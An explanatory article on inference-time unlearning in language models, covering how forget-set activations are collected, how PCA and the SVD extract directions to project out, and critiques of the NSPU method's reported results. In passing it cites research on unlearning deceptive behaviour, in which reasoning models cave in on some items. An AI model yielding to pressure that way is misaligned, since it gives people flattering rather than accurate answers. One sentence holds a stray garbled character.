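# Finding the principal directions of a forget set in a language model's activations and projecting them out at inference time

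## Background: forget sets, hidden states and projection

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of particular training data from a trained model. For large language models, the demand comes mainly from privacy law (the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's GDPR), copyright disputes, and concern about knowledge that helps people do harm. Most unlearning methods change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A smaller family instead alters the vectors that the model computes while it runs. One method in this family finds the few directions along which those vectors mostly lie when the model processes the unwanted text, then subtracts the components along those directions from every vector. *Shadow Unlearning* (2026), by Srivasthav P, Urlana and colleagues, proposed the central published version of this method, Neuro-Semantic Projector Unlearning (NSPU).

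### What unlearning asks for

An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set holds the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence should be removed. The retain set holds everything else or, in practice, a sample of text on which the model should behave as before. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines success by how closely the unlearned model's behaviour matches that of a model retrained without the forget set.

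For a large model, hardly anyone can compute the reference, a model retrained without the forget set. Retraining costs too much, and outside auditors have no access to the proprietary data. Qiu and colleagues therefore set a looser goal, that the model should lose the content of the forget set and keep all other content. Benchmarks use smaller problems for which the reference can be computed. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, consists of questions about fictional authors. Experimenters fine-tune one model on all the authors and another, the reference, on all but a small percentage of them. TOFU covers only the fine-tuning stage, though, which is probably an easier case than a fact scattered across a pretraining corpus.

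Some unlearning requests cover particular passages, while others cover everything about one person or book. The broader requests are harder to fulfill because facts about one person are connected to facts about others. The usual approach is to write or collect texts about the person and use them as the forget set. The directions a method can extract then depend on which texts are in the set.

### Why leave the weights alone

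The simplest way to edit the weights is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set to make its answers less probable. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) list four objections to weight editing in general: every new request requires more training, the training often wrecks the model, damage accumulates over repeated requests, and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) can partly undo the forgetting. In their tests on TOFU, gradient ascent reduced the model's general usefulness to zero at all three sizes of Llama model when the forget set was 5% of the data. Their own method, GUARD-IT, stores the content to be forgotten as a small library of vectors outside the model, which takes between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one GPU. An operator can inspect, update or withdraw those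 vectors.

Editing the weights sometimes works better than leaving them alone. With the same 5% forget set, the weight-editing method UNDIAL beat GUARD-IT on the combined score for forgetting and usefulness at 3 billion parameters (0.64 against 0.61) and at 8 billion (0.64 against 0.58), although UNDIAL hardly forgot anything at 3 billion when the forget set was 1%. With GUARD-IT, the forgotten content also stays in the parameters, as Turani and colleagues state, and tuning cannot remove it. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the intervention, so the approach suits a company that serves a model through an interface and keeps the weights private.

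### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector of d numbers for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and d = 4,096.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes two contributions and adds them:

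h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and m(ℓ) comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Bau Lab's course notes trace the term to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The additive design makes an intervention at a single layer plausible, because all later layers take their input from the same sum. Subtracting a component at layer ℓ therefore removes it from everything downstream, unless a later layer recomputes it and adds it back.

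There is some direct evidence that small parts of this stream carry specific information. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that models write features into subspaces with very few dimensions, which later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions. However, the mechanism studied suppresses items in a list within the prompt, which is quite different from recalling a stored fact.

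### Concepts as directions

Removing directions removes knowledge only if the knowledge lies along them. This assumption is a specific form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are).

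The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that linear directions approximate many features well enough to be useful. This is to be expected partly because networks consist largely of linear maps, which handle such features with little distortion. The weak version has considerable support, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as a feature outside the "some". They propose that claims of linearity always name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

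Two results in their survey show how much this matters. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear probe (a simple classifier on the hidden states) distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. The experimenters had first tried to decode the stones by colour, when the information was linearly decodable by player. In the另 second result, a linear map from subject to object captures relations such as country and capital, whose terms often occur together in the training data, but fails for rarer pairs such as company and chief executive. This is a concern for unlearning because forget sets in privacy cases consist largely of rare facts about individuals. A linear filter may still remove such facts, since a subspace can hold information that no single linear map decodes, but the result is a reason to test the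 assumption for each forget set.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a model forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that one can read a feature from the hidden state, but only an intervention can show whether the model relies on the probe's direction when it produces its answer.

Unlearning methods usually make the more specific assumption that the activations for one topic lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. *Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "useful geometric prior", which is a fair description.

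### Orthogonal projection

For a vector v and a unit vector u (a vector of length 1), the number uᵀv measures how far v extends along u, and (uᵀv)u is the orthogonal projection of v onto u. Subtracting this projection from v leaves a vector at right angles to u. For example, if v = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then uᵀv is 3 and the projection is (3, 0). Subtracting the whole projection gives (0, 4), and subtracting half of it gives (1.5, 4).

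To remove k directions at once, one takes k unit vectors at right angles to each other and makes them the columns of a d-by-k matrix U. The projection of v onto the subspace they span is UUᵀv, and the edited vector is

v′ = v − αUUᵀv = (I − αUUᵀ)v

where I is the identity matrix and α is the strength, 1 for full removal and 0.5 for half. The matrix in brackets is the unlearning filter. If k is 10 and d is 4,096, it leaves 4,086 dimensions exactly as they were.

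Despite that number, the projection can affect other concepts, because their directions need not be orthogonal to the one removed. Suppose the model represents a concept worth keeping by the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8). Whether this does harm depends on how later layers read the concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A linear readout still recovers each perfectly, because the readout vector for one is orthogonal to the direction of the other. If the readout vector for the kept concept is likewise orthogonal to the removed direction, the projection does not change its output. A readout along (0.6, 0.8) itself would drop from 1 to 0.64. Models are thought to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition,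 and in that case the readouts cannot all be perfectly separated.

### Principal components and the singular value decomposition

Principal component analysis (PCA) supplies the columns of U. Suppose that n hidden states from the forget set form the rows of an n-by-d matrix, and let X be that matrix after subtracting the mean row from every row. The first principal component is the unit vector along which the rows of X vary most:

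u₁ = the unit vector u that maximises ‖Xu‖²

The second maximises the same quantity among vectors at right angles to u₁, and so on.

In practice software gets all of them in one step from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a product of a rotation, a stretching and another rotation:

X = AΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and component i accounts for a share σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the total variance. For the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the squared singular values are 18 and 2, so the horizontal direction accounts for 90% of the variance. With k = 1, PCA would keep that direction and drop the vertical one. Papers differ in how they lay out the data matrix. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) puts one sample in each column, so its directions are the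 left singular vectors, whereas Srivasthav P and colleagues put one in each row and use the right singular vectors.

PCA ranks directions only by variance. Hidden states from a set of questions may vary most with the length or grammatical form of the question, and the retain set shares this variation. PCA also subtracts the mean hidden state first, which removes whatever all the forget texts have in common. An SVD of the uncentred matrix keeps it. A "forget subspace" is therefore a statistical summary of the forget set's activations, and linking it to the knowledge in question requires separate evidence.

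### Where the method comes from

Most of the early work, up to 2023, was research on bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) ran PCA on the differences between the 300-dimensional word vectors of ten pairs such as "she" and "he", and found one direction that explained most of the variance. Removing that direction from words that should be neutral reduced the share of analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped from 19% to 6%. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) then showed that the distances between the "neutralised" words still reflected gender, so the bias could be recovered. In response, *Null It Out* (2020) repeated the projection, because a newly trained classifier could often still predict the attribute after one round. *LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a closed-form formula, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses as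 its main eraser. All of this work starts from a labelled attribute or from word pairs that define one, whereas a forget set is only a collection of examples.

Kodge and colleagues brought the idea to unlearning in 2023, using a "Forget Space" and a "Retain Space" for image classifiers and building the projection into the weights. In December 2025, *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* used an unlearning subspace at inference time in models that handle images and text, with a second subspace to protect general reasoning. In January 2026, NSPU placed a fixed filter, built from anonymised forget data, inside a text-only model. Two methods from May 2026 use related geometry for other purposes. GUARD-IT rotates hidden states away from a forget direction, but only for prompts that resemble the forget set. Tan and colleagues instead train the weights so that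 hidden states for the unwanted topic move into a subspace typical of refusals and expressions of uncertainty.

### The procedure in five steps

1. **Collect activations.** Run the unchanged model on the forget set, record hidden states at a chosen layer ℓ, and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
2. **Extract directions.** Apply PCA or the SVD to the matrix and keep the first k directions as the columns of U.
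3. **Separate shared directions.** Compare the forget subspace with activations from the retain set, and take out or protect what the two have in common. NSPU, which uses no retain set to build its filter, goes straight from step 2 to step 4.
4. **Build and place the filter.** Compute I − αUUᵀ for a chosen strength α and insert it at layer ℓ, where it multiplies each hidden state as the model runs.
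5. **Test the result.** Question the filtered model on the forget set and the retain set, compare it with a retrained reference where one exists, and try to get the forgotten material back.

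## Collecting activations for the forget set

Every later step starts from the matrix H of recorded hidden states, which has n rows and d columns. Four choices determine H: the text the model reads, the token whose hidden state goes into the matrix, the number of samples, and the layer.

### The text

Suppose the forget set contains a question about where a certain author was born, with the answer "Lisbon". If the model reads only the question, its hidden states encode the subject, the form of the question and whatever the model has already retrieved for its answer. The filter will act on nearly the same states when someone asks the question. But if the collected activations differ mainly because of phrasing, the filter will damage answers to any similarly phrased question, whoever it is about.

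If the input contains both the question and the answer, the hidden states over the answer represent "Lisbon" because the word is there, whether or not the model could have recalled it. A filter built from them may hinder the model from writing about Lisbon in any context, while the question alone still triggers the recall. *Nullify* (2026) uses the question and answer together, but compares them with the same question followed by "I don't know". Whole passages suit books and articles, and Turani and colleagues record activations over entire documents. Passages capture topic and style, so a bad choice shows up as worse performance on other texts of the same genre.

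One way to reduce the influence of phrasing is to vary it. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) put facts about real people and things from Wikipedia and Wikidata into five kinds of prompt. These ask for the fact directly, ask for it within a broader context, ask the model to confirm it, call for an explanation, or contain a false claim about the subject. Because the prompts share a subject, they help a method that uses the average activation, as theirs does for its main direction, more than one that uses PCA on centred data, which discards the average.

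### The token

A 60-token prompt yields 60 hidden states at each layer. In the usual design, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last prompt token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Tan and colleagues treat this state as a summary of the planned response, citing work in which simple probes on such states predicted the response's length or the eventual multiple-choice answer. The summary can be incomplete. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a probe at the end of the prompt was barely better than chance at predicting which items the model would cave in on (an AUC of at most 0.68 for one model and 0.58 for the other, where 0.5 is chance). Both were reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, so the outcome may not have been settled by the end of the prompt.

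Recording activations at every token avoids relying on a single position. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this for each example in the forget set, so n is the number of tokens and grows quickly. Long texts then outweigh short ones, and most rows come from ordinary words such as "the". *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) argues that only a small subset of tokens carries a useful signal for forgetting and that the rest mainly add noise. Its argument starts by assuming something similar and concerns gradients in weight editing, but uninformative tokens seem likely to dilute the signal in H too. If they do, the leading directions separate punctuation from nouns and look much the same for any text.

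Averaging over tokens gives one row per text. Turani and colleagues average over the whole document, so a three-token name in a 60-token text contributes a twentieth of the result. Tan and colleagues average only over a short window around the name when they train their model.

In NSPU, n is the number of forget samples, so each sample must yield a single vector. Srivasthav P and colleagues do not say in their method section which token or average this vector comes from, so anyone repeating the work would have to check the code.

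### Outlier coordinates

Whichever tokens go into H, a few can outweigh all the others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a few coordinates at a single token position, usually the first, reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and hardly change from one input to the next. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these massive activations to the feed-forward network of one layer, the seventh in Qwen3-4B. The residual stream then carries them onward with nearly the same direction and length. The model uses the token with the massive activations, since other tokens direct a large share of their attention to it, but that token holds almost nothing specific to the text.

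A hidden state's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its length. Suppose one token in 100 has a hidden state of length 100, always in the same direction, and the others have length 1. The variance along that direction is about 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, while the other tokens together contribute about 1. The first principal component then accounts for about 99% of the variance but carries no information about the forget set.

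Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured hidden states in the middle layers of ten models on Wikipedia text and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Dropping the first token of each text reduced that component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so outliers must also occur at later positions in that model.

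A cutoff on activation length deals with such cases if it is strict enough. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, excluding tokens whose activations were more than five times as long as the median removed 0.8% of tokens and reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, a cutoff of twenty times the median removed almost no tokens and left the share at 75%, while a cutoff of five times the median reduced it to 8%.

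Averaging activations over tokens does not remove the effect of the first token's large activation. If the first token always has the same activation vector, with norm 1,000, and other tokens have activations of norm 1, the first token contributes a vector of norm 25 to the average for a 40-token text and 20 for a 50-token text. The first principal component of such averages measures the length of the text.

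A filter built on the outlier direction would remove something the model needs for all text, and the damage would appear immediately on the retain set. Earlier signs of the problem are that one component holds nearly all the variance, its weight is concentrated on a few coordinates, and unrelated text yields the same component. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops a large coordinate from dominating. Directions that are orthogonal after this rescaling are generally not orthogonal before it, so the intervention must also work in the rescaled space, as it does in that method.

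Srivasthav P and colleagues do not describe any step for handling outliers. Outliers may affect their filter less because it sits near the output. Delisle and Tan found that the first component's share was much smaller at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, though they checked this in only one model.

### The number of samples

With n samples, H has at most n independent directions, or n − 1 after centring, however large d is. If a request to forget one person comes with twenty questions, H has at most 19 directions after centring, and many of those will reflect how the questions are worded.

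The samples can also vary less than their number suggests. Srivasthav P and colleagues describe their synthetic forget data, MuFU, as 2,000 author profiles in five domains, but their generation instructions and per-domain counts give 2,000 question-answer pairs. Each domain has 400 pairs, twenty for each of twenty people. Another question about the same person adds less variation for PCA to capture than a question about a new person would.

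Mahmood and colleagues tested the stability of their main direction by resampling the activations 50 times and checking that its effect stayed clearly different from zero. To test a subspace, one could split the people into two halves, extract directions from each half, and check whether they match. Directions that appear in only one half reflect the particular people sampled.

### The layer

NSPU records activations and applies its filter at the same layer, close to the output (layer 31 in Mistral-7B and layer 39 in Llama-13B). Srivasthav P and colleagues chose this position because they report that forget-set and retain-set activations become steadily more separated in deeper layers.

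It is not clear that they measured this. Their appendix defines two distances, one between average hidden states and one between whole distributions, and both compare the original model with the filtered model on the forget set. Srivasthav P and colleagues point out that with the filter at layer 31, the two models are identical at all earlier layers. Both distances would then be zero at those layers instead of growing steadily, so the published curve must come from another set-up or another comparison. Hidden states also tend to get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the running sum, and this alone increases the distance between averages.

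Even a real separation between the forget set and the retain set would not show where the model stores the knowledge, because the sets also differ in ways unrelated to the model's knowledge of them. To produce MuFU, Srivasthav P and colleagues instructed Gemini-2.5-pro to write questions that were as different as possible from the TOFU questions, which serve as the retain set, and that a classifier could reliably separate from them. A model not trained on either set would presumably separate them too, so running the comparison on such a model would be a useful control.

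*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* reports that a probe distinguished two kinds of prompt with 99% accuracy before unlearning and 93–99% afterwards. The probe separated them by differences in the prompts themselves, which unlearning did not change, so the separation was not linked to what was removed.

A fact may also be easiest to see well after the layer that wrote it, since the residual stream carries it forward to later layers. *TULIP* (2026) tested this by running a model fine-tuned on the forget set and a comparison model, called the oracle, on the same text. It then copied the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one intermediate layer and the final position into the oracle, and let the oracle finish the computation. The oracle's accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.61 to 1.00. The answer was thus already complete at the intermediate layer, and the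 remaining layers only had to read it out. A filter near the output can still block the answer, but it doesn't stop the model from recalling it.

Most other methods intervene in earlier layers. Mahmood and colleagues rely on causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name in a prompt and then restores single hidden states to see which ones bring the fact back. Such experiments located factual recall mainly in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. Turani and colleagues tried different layers and strengths and got their best results in the first quarter of the stack. They suggest that associations with a person or thing form earlier than the abstract traits that other steering methods target, and that an early change leaves the model more layers in which to recover a coherent state. Their intervention is a rotation that acts only on selected prompts, so the best layer for a permanent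 projection could differ. Still, comparing results across layers is better evidence for choosing a layer than a plot of separation. *Neuralyzing the Trace* uses the fourth layer before the output and does not claim that this is optimal.

| Source | Text | Tokens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivasthav P and colleagues | Anonymised forget samples | One vector per sample | 31 (Mistral-7B), 39 (Llama-13B) |
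| Turani and colleagues | Documents | Average of all | 4 of 16, 7 of 28, 8 of 32 (Llama models) |
| Tan and colleagues | Synthetic prompts with the name | Average around the name | Several |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Five kinds of prompt on one subject | Average of all | Feed-forward networks, layer by layer |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Forget-set examples | Every token | Feed-forward outputs of all 32 layers |

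### Working from anonymised text

NSPU adds the restriction that the operator who builds the filter never sees the original forget set. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, replaces names, places, dates, phone numbers and other identifiers with tags. For example, a question about a crime writer born in Taipei on a given date becomes one about a crime writer born in LOCATION on DATETIME, and the answer, the writer's name, becomes PERSON.

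The tagged text produces different hidden states from the original, so Srivasthav P and colleagues train a small network, the aligner, to estimate the original hidden state from the anonymised one. It has three linear layers, which take 4,096 numbers to 8,192, then to 8,192 again and back to 4,096. With φ(x) for the hidden state of text x at the chosen layer and P for the aligner, the loss for each pair of texts is

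L_align = ‖P(φ(x_anon)) − φ(x_orig)‖²

The pairs come from six public datasets of personal information, which the experimenters anonymised with the same tool. They report a total of about 21,240 pairs, but their counts for the six datasets add up to 26,240. Either total is small for a network with about 134 million weights. Once trained, the aligner receives the hidden states of the anonymised forget set, and its outputs become the rows of H.

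Training cannot recover the identities that anonymisation removes. Two questions that ask for different people's employee numbers in the same words become identical after tagging, so they give the same hidden state and the same row of H. No direction extracted from H can distinguish the two people. A network trained on squared error minimises its expected error by predicting the average of all the originals that fit its input, which here means the average over everyone the question could be about. The forget subspace therefore describes kinds of question and their contexts much more than individuals.

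The training objective has a second part, meant to stop anyone from turning the estimated hidden states back into text. For each estimate, a search looks for the input embedding x* whose hidden state comes closest to it. The distance of x* from the original input then counts in the aligner's favour:

L = L_align − λ‖x* − x_orig‖²

The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and privacy. The two terms conflict because, if the estimate is perfect, the original input matches it perfectly, and finding that input would reduce the reward to zero. It is unclear how much the privacy term shaped the aligner that Srivasthav P and colleagues tested, because their appendix describes training on squared error alone. Their compute estimate also includes no searches for x*, each of which would need repeated passes through the language model.

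### How good the estimates are

Srivasthav P and colleagues compare the aligner's estimates with the true hidden states in two tables. One covers the five MuFU domains and reports cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). The other covers four versions of the forget set with different shares of TOFU questions, and also reports R², the share of the variance in the true hidden states that the estimates explain.

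| Model | Average cosine, five domains | Cosine, four versions | R², four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.71 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.92 to 0.93 | −2.05 to 0.44 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.68 | 0.92 to 0.93 | −2.05 to 0.44 |
| Llama-13B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.47 to 0.57 |

In the table with R², all twenty numbers are the same for Mistral and OLMoE. The two models have different designs and hidden states of different sizes (4,096 and 2,048), so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error. R² also drops from 0.44 to −1.06 when the share of TOFU questions rises from 5% to 25%, even though the squared error stays at 1.04. By the printed formula, this would require the variance of the true hidden states to shrink to about a quarter of its earlier value. Perhaps the experimenters calculated R² separately for each coordinate and averaged the results, which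 lets a few coordinates with little variance pull the average far down.

A cosine similarity of 0.92 is compatible with a negative R². Suppose the true hidden states are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the aligner estimates (5, −1) for the first and (5, 1) for the second. The cosine is 24/26, or 0.92, because the aligner gets the large shared component of 5 right. But the squared error is 4 for each vector and the variance around the mean is 1, so R² is 1 − 4/1 = −3. Always predicting the mean, (5, 0), would give an R² of 0 and a cosine of 0.98. When all vectors share a large mean, the cosine mostly measures whether the aligner has learned that mean.

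Centring the data for PCA removes this mean, which is the part the aligner estimates best. Only the differences between samples remain, and a negative R² means that the estimates of those differences are worse than no estimate at all. PCA could still find the right direction by luck, as it would in the example, where the estimates vary along the same axis as the true vectors but with reversed signs. With a third coordinate, it can fail completely. If the true hidden states are (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0) and the estimates are (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1), the cosine rises to 0.96 and R² to −1, but PCA returns a direction at right angles to the true one. A filter built from that direction would leave all the real differences in place.

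The estimated directions are probably somewhat related to the true ones for the two Llama models, where R² is between 0.47 and 0.77, but the published results give little reason to expect this for Mistral and OLMoE. A direct test would extract one subspace from the true activations and another from the aligner's estimates, then measure the angles between them. Srivasthav P and colleagues had both sets of vectors but report only similarities between individual vectors.

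They also report cosines for sports questions that contain only one kind of identifier. With Llama-13B, these are 0.85 for names, 0.84 for places and for phone numbers, and 0.80 for dates. They take these as evidence that NSPU erases the intended entity, but the cosines describe the aligner before any filter exists. No network can infer a phone number from the tag that replaced it, so the 0.84 for phone numbers must come largely from the rest of the sentence and from the shared mean.

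Tan and colleagues instead avoid the original data by asking the requester for only a name. The operator inserts the name into general templates and records or trains on the hidden states around it. The operator learns whom the request concerns, which NSPU is designed to conceal, but sees none of the facts in the forget set. Because the activations come from the real name, no aligner is needed to estimate them.

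## Extracting the principal directions and choosing how many

Getting from the matrix H to the d-by-k matrix U takes four steps:

1. Centre H by subtracting its mean row from every row, or leave it as it is.
2. Compute the SVD, H = AΣVᵀ.
3. Order the columns of V, the right singular vectors, by singular value from largest to smallest. Most software returns them in this order.
4. Keep the first k of them as the columns of U.

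The SVD determines each vector only up to its sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, corrects the sign because steering adds the vector to the hidden state, and the wrong sign would push the model in the opposite direction. A filter doesn't need this correction, since UUᵀ stays the same when a column of U changes sign. The two remaining decisions are whether to centre and how large to make k. A bad choice on either can produce a filter that misses the knowledge altogether.

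### The 95% rule

Srivasthav P and colleagues choose k by explained variance. They keep the smallest number of components that accounts for at least 95% of the total:

k = min { j : σ₁² + … + σⱼ² ≥ 0.95 (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) }

They treat the remaining 5% as "stochastic noise". The rule needs only H, so an operator can use it without the retain set or the original forget set. They report the filter strengths used for each model, but not the values of k.

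The size of the data still limits k. One MuFU domain supplies 400 samples, so after centring at most 399 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-7B have variance. The SVD gives no information about the other 3,697. If the variance were spread evenly over the 399 directions, the rule would keep 380. A vector unrelated to the forget set would then have about 9% of its squared length (380/4,096) inside the forget subspace by chance. The average activations of the domain's twenty people can differ along at most 19 directions, so a 380-dimensional subspace would mostly describe variation among questions about the same person.

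A variance threshold also cannot separate signal from noise. Suppose the 400 samples were pure noise, with the same true variance along all 4,096 directions. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law from random-matrix theory, the squared singular values would range from about 0.47 to 1.72 times their average. The top direction would seem to hold more than three times the variance of the bottom one, and the rule would keep more than 350 directions of pure noise.

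Outliers cause the opposite failure. For GPT-2, which behaves much like Llama-3.1-8B here, Delisle and Tan report that the first component's share is 96.7% with the first token of each text and 3.9% without it. The 95% rule therefore stops at k = 1 and keeps only the outlier direction when H includes that token, but needs at least 25 components when H excludes it.

The threshold need not be 95%. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal proceedings, used a 50% threshold to find the main components of emotionally neutral stories, then removed those components from its emotion directions. With the resulting directions, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. This result supports the directions but does not show that 50% was better than any other threshold.

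### Cheaper decompositions

With 400 rows, the SVD takes very little compute. It needs on the order of 10 billion operations, whereas running a 7-billion-parameter model on one 128-token text takes about 1.8 trillion. The compute becomes noticeable when H has one row per token and the method needs a separate decomposition for every layer.

For that case, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses randomised SVD. The algorithm multiplies H by slightly more than k random vectors, finds an orthonormal basis Q for the products, and computes an exact SVD of the much smaller matrix QᵀH. The right singular vectors of QᵀH approximate the leading ones of H. For N tokens and K components, the paper gives the number of operations as proportional to NK², compared with Nd² for the full SVD. The NK² figure omits the multiplications by H, which take about NdK operations, but randomised SVD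 still takes far fewer operations when K is much smaller than d.

Pivoted QR decomposition is a simpler substitute for the SVD. It takes the longest vector in the data as the first direction, subtracts the component along that direction from all the other vectors, takes the longest remainder as the second direction, and so on. Lizzo and Heck (2026) report in *QR-Erase* that it took 65–68% less time. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the time fell from 278 seconds to 92. They measured this on random square matrices with a two-core laptop processor, so the saving on a 400-row matrix would be seconds at most.

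Lizzo and Heck decomposed matrices of the weight changes caused by fine-tuning on the forget set, rather than activations, and subtracted the extracted part from the weights. The two decompositions, pivoted QR and the SVD, gave similar results. With a forget set of 10% of TOFU, pivoted QR scored 0.243 for forgetting and 0.594 for usefulness, while the SVD scored 0.257 and 0.605. In theory, the two subspaces are close when the singular values drop sharply after the kth. Without such a drop, pivoted QR can give a direction to a single unusual sample just because its vector is long.

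### What centring removes

Suppose that a forget set yields four activations with three coordinates each:

(4, 1, 0), (−4, 1, 0), (2, 1, 1), (−2, 1, −1)

The second coordinate represents the concept to be forgotten and is 1 for every forget sample and 0 for all retain text. The first coordinate varies widely and might reflect how each question is worded.

The mean row is (0, 1, 0), and subtracting it gives (4, 0, 0), (−4, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, −1). The concept has disappeared from the data. The matrix HᵀH, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values, is now

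| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| **2nd** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3rd** | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Its eigenvalues are 40.42, 1.58 and 0. The first accounts for 40.42/42, or 96.2%, of the variance and corresponds to the direction (0.995, 0, 0.104), so the 95% rule selects only this direction. At full strength, the filter turns (4, 1, 0) into (0.04, 1, −0.41), which removes nearly all the variation in wording but leaves the concept unchanged.

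Without centring, the middle entry of HᵀH is 4 instead of 0, and the result changes:

| Direction | Squared singular value | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.995, 0, 0.104) | 40.42 | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 4.00 | 8.7% | 96.6% |
| (−0.104, 0, 0.995) | 1.58 | 3.4% | 100% |

The rule now keeps two directions, and the second is exactly the concept. The filter turns (4, 1, 0) into (0.04, 0, −0.41).

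Centred PCA subtracts the mean of the forget samples, which contains what they all share, and finds how they differ from one another. If every sample concerns the same person, that person's identity is likely to be mostly in the mean, so centring discards it. In a MuFU domain with twenty people, identity varies from sample to sample and centred PCA can pick some of it up, but the domain itself is in the mean. Srivasthav P and colleagues do not say whether they centre H, but they call the step PCA, and standard PCA software centres the data automatically.

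### Putting the mean back

One remedy is to make the mean a direction of its own. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test this in *HeadEdit*, using a filter of the same form as NSPU's. They apply it to the last hidden state to correct habits such as calling unnecessary tools. Each row of their data is the difference between the hidden states for a bad response and a good response to the same prompt. Their first direction is the normalised mean difference, v_μ = μ/‖μ‖. To get the other k − 1 directions, they remove any component along v_μ from the centred rows and take the top k − 1 directions of what is left.

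Ordinary centred PCA lost part of the mean in all three models that He and colleagues tested. Eight centred directions captured 80% of the mean's squared length in Gemma, 62% in Qwen and 43% in Llama. In Llama, using the mean as one of the eight directions raised the accuracy of decisions about tool use from 65.6% to 66.8%, and the share of necessary tool calls that the model still made from 94.0% to 97.5%. These gains are modest and come from one model on one task, and they treat them as such.

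*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also counts the mean as a "0th" component and reports that this helps. However, its formula subtracts the components along the mean and the centred directions separately, as if these were all orthogonal, which they may not be. If the mean points along (0.6, 0.8) and the first centred direction is (1, 0), subtracting both components from (1, 0) gives (−0.36, −0.48) instead of zero. The procedure of He and colleagues avoids this by removing the mean direction before finding the others.

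Skipping the centring is simpler and works in the four-vector example, but real hidden states have a complication. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) models each activation as

xᵢ = f + b + vᵢ

where f is what the samples in the dataset share, b is an offset common to all the model's activations, and vᵢ is specific to the sample. Averaging over many samples cancels the vᵢ but leaves f + b, so the raw mean contains the offset as well as the concept.

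Suppose all text in the example also has an offset of 10 in a fourth coordinate. The uncentred SVD then puts 90.6% of the total on (0, 0.10, 0, 0.995), which is mostly offset, and the first two directions together account for 99.6%. The filter removes most of the forget activation, turning (4, 1, 0, 10) into (0.04, 0, −0.41, 0), but it also removes nearly all of the offset from retain text, turning (3, 0, 1, 10) into (−0.07, −0.99, 0.68, 0.10). The two kinds of text still differ by 0.99 in the concept coordinate. Adding the raw mean as a separate direction would do the same damage. The mean that He and colleagues use is safer because subtracting one response's hidden state from the other's cancels the offset.

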